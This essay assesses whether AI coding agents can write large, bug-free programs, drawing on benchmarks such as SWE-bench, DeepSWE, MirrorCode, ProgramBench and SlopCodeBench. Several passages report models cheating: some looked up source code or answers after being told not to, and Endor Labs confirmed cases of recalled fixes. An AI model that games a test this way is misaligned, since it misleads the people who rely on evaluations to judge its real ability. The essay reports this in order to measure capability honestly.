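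Runs that looked up the answer accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, or 63%, but blocking the shortcut lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without looking. Copying therefore inflated the score by about a fifth, which is a lot, but far less than one might infer from the 63%.

### Tasks that nobody had solved before

The startup Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for its benchmark DeepSWE to keep models from relying on memory. The tasks cover 91 active repositories in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never submits the solutions to the projects, so they don't end up in public code. The agents have no internet access. Hand-written checks test the finished program's behavior without requiring a particular implementation, which should avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

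The tasks are also bigger. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes one that asks for a new feature in a small programming language, so that programs can take every second or third item from a list. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* reports that its solutions contain 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, although its prompts are about half as long.

Here are Datacurve's launch scores beside Vals AI's results for the same models on Verified. Both used the same simple scaffold, though the models' settings may differ:

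| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 32% |

These models' scores differ by about five points on Verified and by 38 on DeepSWE. Sonnet 4.6 scores nearly as high as GPT-5.5 on Verified, the older benchmark, but solves less than half as many of DeepSWE's new tasks. The lower scores on DeepSWE don't measure contamination, because harder tasks would also lower them. But memory can't explain how GPT-5.5 built 70% of the features in the new set, since nobody had built them before.

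Datacurve revised the benchmark in June 2026, removing tests that gave inconsistent results and grading the code in a clean environment. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* reports that scores and rankings barely moved. The launch scores predate Claude Opus 5, which scored 97% on Verified, so they don't show how well that model handles original tasks.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

All these benchmarks run the code and check its behavior. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions, and includes tests and documentation.

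METR first looked into this in August 2025, in *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches closely and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed the hidden tests. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the main function.

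The sample was tiny, and METR's staff were not the maintainers. They also estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, roughly a third of the time the whole job had taken, so even a patch that was unacceptable as it stood could save most of the work.

The follow-up in March 2026 was much more careful. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so a good part of any rejection rate comes from disagreement between reviewers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

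After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks on average. Subtracting METR's adjusted gap of 24 percentage points leaves a little over 30% of tasks with a patch that maintainers would have merged, compared with about 21% without the adjustment. Some maintainers objected to style, but others found that a patch broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

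METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on what models can do. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers' complaints were becoming less serious with newer models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to having only poor code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the effect was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

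A later benchmark suggests the gap had not closed by June 2026. According to Hyrax, the AI company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change, and spend over 40 hours on each task. Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 88.6% on Verified, met those requirements on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. No model did better, although low scores are expected on a benchmark's hardest subset.

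### How badly the claim failed

The claim that code models can't work inside a real codebase is false. Models from 2024 and 2025 produced a fix that maintainers found acceptable on about a fifth of METR's tasks at the first attempt, even without correcting for how often the maintainers rejected human work. In 2023, Claude 2 passed the tests on at most one task in twenty when it was given the right files.

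The headline scores overstate how completely the skeptical forecasts failed. For models up to late 2025, a score on Verified was roughly double the share of tasks on which a maintainer would have accepted the patch. Halving the September 2026 score of 97% would give just under 50%, but that is probably too low, since newer models may well write cleaner code than those METR tested. The 70% score on DeepSWE, from an older model, is a better guide to whether models can make unfamiliar changes that work.

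A skeptic can still defend the narrower claim that an agent's first patch often needs a person's corrections before it can be merged. The published reviews support this for models up to mid-2026, at least on demanding projects. It is a much smaller claim than the forecast that models would remain sophisticated autocomplete, because an agent whose patch needs half an hour of corrections has already found the right files, understood most of the problem and written code that runs.

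## 2025 and 2026: whole programs written from a specification

A model that fixes a bug works within decisions people have already made about which programming language to use, how to divide the code into files and how the parts exchange data. To write a whole program, a model has to make these decisions itself and keep thousands of lines consistent with them. Skeptics doubted that any model would do this soon, and Marcus set the threshold at 10,000 lines. OpenAI's 2021 experiment with chained operations seemed to support their view.

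Testing the claim requires large programs and an exact definition of correct behavior for each one, which takes a long time to write from scratch. In 2026 two groups avoided this work by taking existing programs, withholding the source code and asking models to write new programs that behave the same way. Their first results looked contradictory. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take a person weeks. In May, the other group reported that none of nine models had fully rebuilt any of 200 programs.

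### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that Epoch built with METR. Its 25 targets are command-line programs. They include Unix utilities, compression and cryptography tools, and interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A coding agent can run the original program as often as it likes but can't look inside it. The agent also gets the documentation, a set of example tests and a tool for running them on its own code.

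In an invented example, an agent has to reproduce a calendar utility. It reads in the documentation that the program prints a month, runs the original for February 2024 and copies the layout. It then runs the example tests, and a few fail because the original prints a particular error message for month 13 and the agent's version doesn't. The agent adds the message, runs the tests again and moves on to the next failure. This can go on for days on a large program. The record of the work eventually becomes too long for the model to read, so the scaffold condenses it.

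When the agent submits its program, the scoring software copies the code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a submission that calls the original will fail. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including error messages, on every test. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't succeed by storing the answers to the visible ones. Agents have no internet access and can't use third-party libraries. As a check, Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

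At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. It said those models could handle only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility (quoted in Import AI, 2026).

All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. Ten of the 25 programs are small. If every program counts equally, Opus 4.7's score of 56% means it solved 14, at least four of which must have been medium-sized. Failed attempts typically passed 90% or more of the tests.

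### The gotree rebuild and the large programs

In the best-documented success, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit biologists use to edit and analyze phylogenetic trees, which show how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same job. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, and the run cost $251.

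The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command that changes date annotations. Under the benchmark's rule, gotree therefore remained unsolved. Epoch AI fairly calls the result near-perfect, but it would not satisfy a bet that required flawless code.

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that the targets are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture, so a model can build them in small pieces that resemble its training data. Gotree fits that description fairly well. Its 16,000 lines are spread over 40 commands, an average of at most 400 lines each, and a mistake in one command need not affect the rest. An interpreter is harder to divide because people combine its features freely in the programs they run on it.

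But programmers also try to divide large jobs into small, separate ones, and a model that does this well has solved a good part of the problem. The objection is strongest as a warning about line counts, because a 16,000-line program made of loosely connected pieces is probably much easier to write than one of the same length in which everything depends on everything else.

At launch, no model had solved any of the large programs. One target, Apple's configuration language pkl, has 61,000 lines, nearly four times as many as gotree. Epoch AI let an agent work on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, but the run presumably failed. Epoch AI believes the most complex targets would take a human engineer months.

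### ProgramBench

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a larger scale in *ProgramBench*. Most of them work at Meta, and two, John Yang and Ofir Press, had helped create SWE-bench. They took 200 open-source programs from GitHub, ranging from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code. The median program has 8,635 lines in 50 files. The programs include the video and audio converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

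As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it has no access to the source code or the internet. It may write in any language. Unlike in MirrorCode, it never sees a test, so it has to think of trying an empty file or a negative number to find out how the program handles one. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager questions.

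The researchers had an agent write the tests. The agent ran the original program on varied inputs, recorded what happened, and measured which lines of the source code the tests had reached. It then wrote more tests for the lines they had missed. A separate check flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program didn't crash. The researchers also ran every test on a dummy program that did nothing useful and threw out any test the dummy passed. The result was 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

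ProgramBench's tests check only what a program does, so unlike SWE-bench's tests, they don't fail a correct program because of its function names. An agent can learn the expected behavior by running the original program. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option.

They ran nine models, and none passed all the tests for any program. These are five of the nine, with the share of programs on which each model passed at least 95% of the tests:

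| Model | All tests | At least 95% | Average model calls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Models did best on simple tools such as the file manager nnn and badly on complex systems such as FFmpeg and PHP. The programs ranked in much the same order for every model.

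Yang and colleagues also compared the design of the models' programs with that of the originals. Among the attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The models wrote far fewer functions than people had, and made them longer. A program with most of its code in one file can work well, but it is harder for other programmers to change. The original gotree has 16,000 lines, but a copy shortened in the same proportion would have only about 6,000, so rebuilding a program of more than 10,000 lines is not quite the same achievement as writing one that long.

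### Could the models have remembered the programs?

The targets in both benchmarks are open-source programs, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI checked the models for signs that they had memorized a target. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no signs of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorized. Epoch AI concluded that memorization did not dominate the results, though it could not rule out that memorization helped.

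The successes are good evidence for this conclusion, but the failures are weaker evidence. Well-known programs are probably both larger and more familiar to the models, and a model may remember fragments of a program that is too big for it to rebuild. Remembering parts of the code could still have helped with the medium-sized programs.

In another check, Yang and colleagues made models write each program in a different language from the original's. A model that recites memorized code should do worse under this rule. Scores for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did fall, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed. The improvement would be surprising if memory was important. Yang and colleagues suspect the rule helped because models are poor at choosing the language that suits them best. It raised the share of programs written in Python from 36% to 51%. The check can't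 fully rule out memory, because a model that knows the original well can also translate it.

A more obvious danger is that models look up the answer. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. In most of the flagged runs, the model had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on at least 40% of tasks for these three models, so the exact rates are uncertain. Both benchmarks prevent this kind of cheating by blocking internet access in their standard tests.

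### Why one benchmark gave 56% and the other zero

Opus 4.7 got both of these scores within two months, on tasks that sound almost identical. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | about two thirds | none |
| Language | assigned | the agent's choice |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
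| Standard for success | every test | every test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Program size explains less of the gap than one might expect. ProgramBench includes some very large programs, but half of its targets have fewer than 8,635 lines, and gotree has nearly twice that many. The nine models also failed on the short programs.

The amount of work is a better explanation. The gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average attempt on ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues argue that their limits did not hold the models back, because the agents stopped on their own in 98.1% of runs, but the agents might still have done better if they had kept working. Much like the models of 2021, GPT-5.4 typically wrote almost all its code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file.

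*AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of the April results from MirrorCode, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt gotree and that larger inference budgets let models complete larger projects. A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it, and the visible tests in MirrorCode probably kept the agents working, because a failed test proves that the program isn't finished. Without tests, an agent has to judge for itself whether it has explored enough, and the agents in ProgramBench usually stopped too early.

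Both benchmarks require a program to pass every test, so this rule can't account for the gap by itself. It is much harsher, however, on an agent that can't see the tests. Suppose a program passes each test with a probability of 99%, and the tests are independent. With the median of 770 tests, the probability that it passes all of them is

0.99^770 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,300. If the program passes each test with a probability of 99.9%, its chance of passing them all rises to 46%. Real tests are not independent, since one bug can break dozens of them, but the last few failures still decide the score. An agent in MirrorCode can see most of those failures and repair them. In ProgramBench, it has to guess which unusual inputs somebody else thought of.

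The documentation also matters, especially for very large programs. A page of instructions for a small text tool may describe most of what it does. FFmpeg's instructions explain how to request a video in a certain format, but rebuilding FFmpeg also requires knowing in detail how each format works.

Neither score measures how well AI can write large programs in general. A model scored 56% on MirrorCode with plenty of time and a good set of tests, and two in five of the programs were small. The models that scored 0% on ProgramBench worked briefly and had to discover the requirements on their own. Many programmers write tests before or along with the code, so MirrorCode's setup is not artificial, but somebody has to supply those tests.

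### ProgramBench after May 2026

The score of zero lasted six days. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5, which had not been among the original nine models, had solved the first task. It succeeded at its two highest reasoning settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. SuanNi notes in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* that the model still fell short at cheaper settings.

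By mid-August, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine of the 200 programs (4.5%), more than four times the previous best, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). The newsletter lists SQLite and FFmpeg among the nine. FFmpeg is a surprising inclusion because every model had done badly on it in May.

Yang and colleagues reported that their tests reached only 46.7% of the lines in FFmpeg's source code, so a copy that passes every test and counts as "fully rebuilt" could still lack a large part of what the original does. The tests cover more of most other programs. In a sample of 100 projects, they reached an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. None of the tests measure speed, so a rebuilt video converter might be far too slow to use.

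Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a score of 7.00%, apparently the model's result on ProgramBench. The margin of error, 1.81 percentage points, matches 14 successes in 200 tasks. The score ranked third among 66 models, so at least one other model had done better by early September.

Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request to a less capable model when they flag it as risky. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that they did so on 100% of ProgramBench tasks for Fable 5, the version before 5.1, so the results would have measured the substitute model. The safeguards may have misclassified the probing of a closed program as an attempt to find security holes. If they also rerouted Fable 5.1's tasks, its 7% may understate what the model can do.

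From May to September, the number of fully rebuilt programs rose from none to about 14. That is fast progress, but more than nine out of ten remain unsolved. The strict rule doesn't show how close some of these are, but it avoids partial scores, which can make programs look better than they are. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test may point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests a program passes is not a reliable guide to how much of it works.

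### More computation and more agents

Two later studies varied how agents spend their effort on ProgramBench while keeping the tests hidden. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) split the work between a controller and multiple workers. In each round, the controller reviews what the workers have produced, proposes several next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns one. It might have a worker write a missing feature, check another worker's code, or start over.

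With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,200 model calls per program, this scaffold passed an average of 71.5% of the tests. The same model passed 58.0% in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has the same name as the 2021 model. With the same workers and limit, a simpler controller that chose each step in one go passed 63.7%. Dahal and colleagues found that the more deliberate controller kept improving as they raised the limit over the range they tested, but the simpler one stopped improving. For Claude Opus 4.8, the scaffold's gain over Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was much smaller, from 65.5% to 67.2%.

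A model's score on whole programs depends heavily on the scaffold, the software around it. The 13.5-point difference from the scaffold alone is larger than the difference between many models and their successors. When someone runs a model once in a simple scaffold and reports that it can't do a task, the scaffold may be the reason it failed.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on writing whole programs from a specification. A lead agent divides the task, hands parts of it to other agents and combines their work. Teams running GPT-5.6 Sol did better than a single agent running the same model, but cost three to seven times as much. Adding agents helped most on the easy programs and less on the hard ones.

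Samway and colleagues then restricted when the lead could use helpers. In one version, the helpers only explored the original program and planned, while the lead wrote and checked all the code. This team did as well as one that used helpers for everything, at half the cost. Adding more agents to write code soon stopped helping, because they spread the program over more files that the lead had to fit together.

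Even a much cheaper model was useful as an explorer. When helpers running the small model GPT-5.6 Luna explored for a lead running Sol, the team got 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna wrote code instead, the team did worse than Sol working alone. On another benchmark, Commit0, where the agents start from an outline of the program and can see the tests, helpers were most useful for writing code.

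This result bears on Yellin's argument that real systems are hard to specify. ProgramBench provides a complete specification in the form of a finished program, and agents can test any part of its behavior. Even so, agents gained more from testing that program better than from extra help writing code. Ordinary software projects usually have no finished program to test, so the answers have to come from people.

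### A browser and a compiler

Companies have also used agents on single large projects, spending far more money than a benchmark allows. These demonstrations are weaker evidence than the benchmarks, because a company chooses the project and decides whether to publish the result, but they involve much longer programs.

In January 2026, Cursor described an attempt to build a web browser with agents running mostly on GPT-5.2. The agents worked for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. At first, all the agents had equal status, and they tended to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor got better results when it assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out the plans.

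The browser could display simple web pages, with visible faults. Programmers who downloaded the code soon after the announcement reported that it often failed to compile, which Cursor later fixed. They also found that it used existing libraries to read HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance, so the agents had not written everything from scratch. A million lines of code is a poor measure of what they achieved, and no hidden tests measured how much of the browser worked.

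A compiler is easier to judge, because the programs it translates either run correctly or don't. Yang and colleagues cite a project that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the language C. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines of Rust code and used only Rust's standard library.

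The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the established suites for C compilers. The agents had no internet access, but they had those tests and could compare their work with GCC, the standard open-source compiler. When all 16 agents kept getting stuck on the same bug while building Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could track down different bugs.

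Carlini had the agents write the compiler, but he spent most of his own effort on their tests and working environment. That was a substantial expert contribution, which a customer who only described the compiler he wanted could not have made. The agents also had more help than most commercial projects start with, because C has a detailed published standard and several open-source compilers, which the model had surely encountered in training.

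The finished compiler needed GCC to compile a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a file that runs, were not yet reliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed. He reported that by the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke parts that had worked.

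## Bug-free code: how much of the claim still holds

Carlini's compiler is ten times as long as the programs Marcus had in mind, but the agents that wrote it kept breaking old features as they added new ones. Opus 4.7's best copies of gotree failed one test in 2,001. Neither result refutes Marcus. To do that, AI must reliably write bug-free code longer than 10,000 lines, working from a natural-language specification or conversations with a non-expert, and without just gluing existing libraries together. AI has met some of these conditions, but not yet all of them at once.

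### Length and libraries

The compiler meets the conditions on length and libraries, since the agents used only Rust's standard library. But it isn't clear what Marcus meant by gluing. Nearly all professional programs use libraries for routine jobs such as encrypting passwords, and the person who wrote Manifold's question wondered whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to what a processor runs. The sensible reading is that an AI gets no credit for lines somebody else wrote. Under that rule, the HTML and CSS code that Cursor's browser borrowed wouldn't count, but almost all of the compiler's code would.

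Line counts also penalize concise code. In ProgramBench, models wrote much shorter programs than people had. An AI that needed only 6,000 lines for a job that takes a person 12,000 would fail Marcus's condition unless it padded its code.

### From a description in ordinary language

MirrorCode and ProgramBench give an agent a finished program to copy, which it can use to find out almost anything about what the new one should do. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to Marcus's wording. Its agents get a prose description with some examples and never see the tests.

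The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new description and must extend its earlier program, with no record of its previous conversation. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text or a pattern. Over the next four checkpoints, it must add support for JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of code, automatic corrections, and support for Go, Rust and Java, in that order. If the agent built assumptions about Python into the first version, it has to rewrite a lot of code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

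Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways. The strict score requires the program to pass every test, including the tests from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out those earlier tests. The core score counts only tests of what the description explicitly mentions or shows.

None of the 15 models in the paper passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that supports the project, lists newer models as well. These were some of the best scores by late 2026:

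| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |

The models usually build what the description states. They mostly fail on what it only implies, such as how to handle an unusual input, and a user would call many of those failures bugs.

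GPT-6 Astra strictly solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, a surprisingly small gain. The benchmark may account for some of this. Orlanski and colleagues dropped any problem that the best agents could solve in a single attempt, and an early mistake counts again at later checkpoints. A model can also make a reasonable choice and fail because the tests check something the description doesn't specify, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. Orlanski and colleagues compare the agents' code with human code, but they don't report how many of the tests a human programmer would pass. The low scores therefore show that models don't yet write flawless programs from prose, but they don't show that people would do any better.

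### Code that gets worse with each change

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how well organized the programs were. They gave each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so it rises with every "if" and every loop. A function's mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. The erosion measure is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 9 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 9 each, so the erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

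This invented program's figure is close to the agents' average of 68%. The average for 473 Python projects on GitHub was 34%. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects. In a problem about managing computing resources, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

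The paper reports that erosion grew five times faster per step in the agents' programs than in the human-written ones. That comparison is shaky because each agent step adds a whole set of features, while the human steps were randomly chosen commits, some of which may have been tiny. The difference in the averages is more convincing.

Instructions can remove much of that difference. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below that of the human projects, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

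Poorly organized code can still be correct, so erosion doesn't count against an AI under Marcus's wording. It matters more to someone who wants to keep changing a program after delivery, which is usual for programs of 10,000 lines.

### Users who can't program

Marcus predicted that AI would be unable to produce bug-free code in either of two ways, from a written specification or through conversations with a non-expert. Success in either would refute him. If AI already writes flawless programs from specifications, the forecast is wrong even if nobody has tested AI with non-experts.

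There is little good evidence about the second route. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a product manager at Base44 who wanted the company's product to let users build mobile apps. After about two and a half hours with Claude Fable 5, he had around 90% of what the team needed to put the feature into production. But Anthropic sells the model and chose this customer story, and a product manager at a software company knows far more about software than most people do. It is also unclear who did the last 10% and how hard it was.

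A less favorable example is Lovable, a service that builds websites from chat messages and attracts many people who can't program. In May 2025, Semafor reported that an employee of Replit, a competitor, had scanned 1,645 web applications made with Lovable. In 170 of them, about 10%, anyone could access users' personal information. The models behind the service have improved since, but the example shows why the non-expert condition is difficult to meet. The owners could see that their pages worked but had no way of noticing that the data was exposed.

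Benchmarks with informal instructions don't fill the gap. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests agents on 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with instructions that read like messages between colleagues. The sample instruction on its page is 549 characters long, compared with 5,888 for one from SWE-bench Pro. It is a complaint that a database's replication lag keeps growing, with a request to find out why. The language is casual, but it includes "flush LSN" and "WAL fragments", terms that only someone who works with databases would use.

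### How rarely 10,000 lines are free of bugs

If a program has an average of d defects per 1,000 lines, and they fall independently, the chance that L lines contain none is

exp(−dL/1000)

For one defect per 1,000 lines and a program of 10,000 lines, this is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

One defect per 1,000 lines is a good rate for human programmers. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software. It also cites Microsoft's figure of 0.5 for released applications, and 0.1 for projects that used the "cleanroom" method, in which programmers try to prevent defects through careful design and review. At these rates, the formula gives the following chances:

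| Defects per 1,000 lines | Example | Chance that 10,000 lines have none |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | high end of the industry average | practically zero |
| 1 | low end of the industry average | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | released Microsoft applications | 1 in 150 |
| 0.1 | cleanroom projects | 37% |
| 0.01 | invented | 90% |

These figures are old, and they count only the defects that people found, so the true rates were probably higher.

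Assuming that defects are independent underestimates the chance of a flawless program, because defects cluster. Programs that are easy or come from careful teams tend to have few, while others have many. Suppose the expected number of defects per program follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so that many programs fall well below the average and a few far above it. The chance that a program has no defects is then 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, instead of 1 in 22,000. A programmer whose programs vary this much would sometimes deliver 10,000 perfect lines, but not reliably.

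The word "reliably" makes the requirement even harder to meet. At a hypothetical rate of 0.01 defects per 1,000 lines, a tenth of the rate in cleanroom projects, a judge who asked for 20 programs of 10,000 lines each would have only a 14% chance of getting all 20 bug-free.

The judge also couldn't tell from tests alone whether the code was bug-free. If a program passes n tests on randomly chosen inputs, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 3/n of such inputs. Passing all 2,001 of gotree's tests would therefore still be compatible with about one failure in every 670 uses.

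### Bug-free, or as good as a person's code

There is a good case for holding AI to the literal words. Marcus chose "bug-free", and forecasters shouldn't get to make their wording easier or harder after the event. He and Brundage also kept the phrase in their 2024 bet. Customers have reasons to want software without bugs, and Meyer and Yellin both insisted that nearly right is often not good enough.

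Part of the case for a human standard comes from Marcus's own letter. He defined AGI by comparison with human reliability, and he introduced the five tasks as running from the easiest for most people to those that would require a high degree of expertise, which implies that experts can do the hardest ones. By the arithmetic above, hardly any expert can reliably write 10,000 lines without a single bug. If human programmers don't meet this standard either, an AI's failure to meet it is very weak evidence of how AI compares with people.

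Whether Marcus's claim is true depends on its literal wording, and by late 2026 no published result had shown it to be false. But read literally, the claim earns him little credit for foresight, because a skeptic in 2022 could have made the same prediction about human programmers and expected to be right.

The claim remains unsettled by the human standard, which Manifold's question uses. A fair test would give professional programmers and agents the same specifications, let both test and revise their work, and have reviewers count the bugs without knowing who wrote the code. METR's blind reviews came closest to this, but they dealt with small patches to existing projects.

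### Security flaws in working code

Some of the bugs that matter most don't show up in ordinary use. *BaxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on writing 392 web backends, the parts of a web service that run on the server. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, got 62% of them working correctly. Attacks then succeeded against, on average, about half of each model's working programs.

Endor Labs, which sells security software, runs a similar comparison of coding agents. The agent using Claude Fable 5.1, the newest model in the results, passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and the security tests on 37.4%, so on about half of the tasks it wrote code that worked but was not secure. The previous leader, Opus 5, scored 32.4% on security and Fable 5 scored 19.6%, so security scores are rising quickly from a low level.

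One of the vulnerabilities was in Streamlit, a tool for building data applications. When someone requested a file that didn't exist, the server repeated the requested path in its error message. An attacker could put a script in the path, and the victim's browser would run it. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 removed the path from every error message, logged the details on the server instead, and passed all three security tests. The original code would have passed a functional test because its error message was accurate.

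Endor Labs' percentages probably overstate how often AI writes insecure code in general, because the tests cover places where a vulnerability is possible, and much ordinary code is never exposed to attackers. Some of the successes are also doubtful, because Endor Labs confirmed 17 cases of cheating by Fable 5.1, mostly partial recall of a known fix, and 38 by Opus 5. But even if insecure code is less common overall, a single exploitable flaw in 10,000 lines is enough to fail Marcus's condition.

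### The same task three times

Meeting Marcus's standard of "reliably" takes more than a good average success rate. Researchers measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success.

If a model has a 30% chance of success on every task, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%, and its pass^3 is 0.3^3, or 3%. If it always succeeds on 30% of the tasks and never on the rest, both scores are 30%. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how much a model's success depends on luck.

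CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026) gives both scores for 151 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, as of June:

| Model | Average attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28.9% | 37.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.0% | 36.4% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 33.8% | 26.5% |

GPT-5.5 had nearly the same average as GPT-5.3 Codex but was more consistent. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 57 tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 31 in all three (pass^3), while GPT-5.5 solved 51 at least once and 40 every time. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the metric.

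An individual rather than a research group seems to run this leaderboard, and its scores are far below those others report for SWE-bench Pro. The comparison between the columns is therefore more useful than the scores. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro may also make models look more consistent than they are, since a correct solution to a broken task can fail every time.

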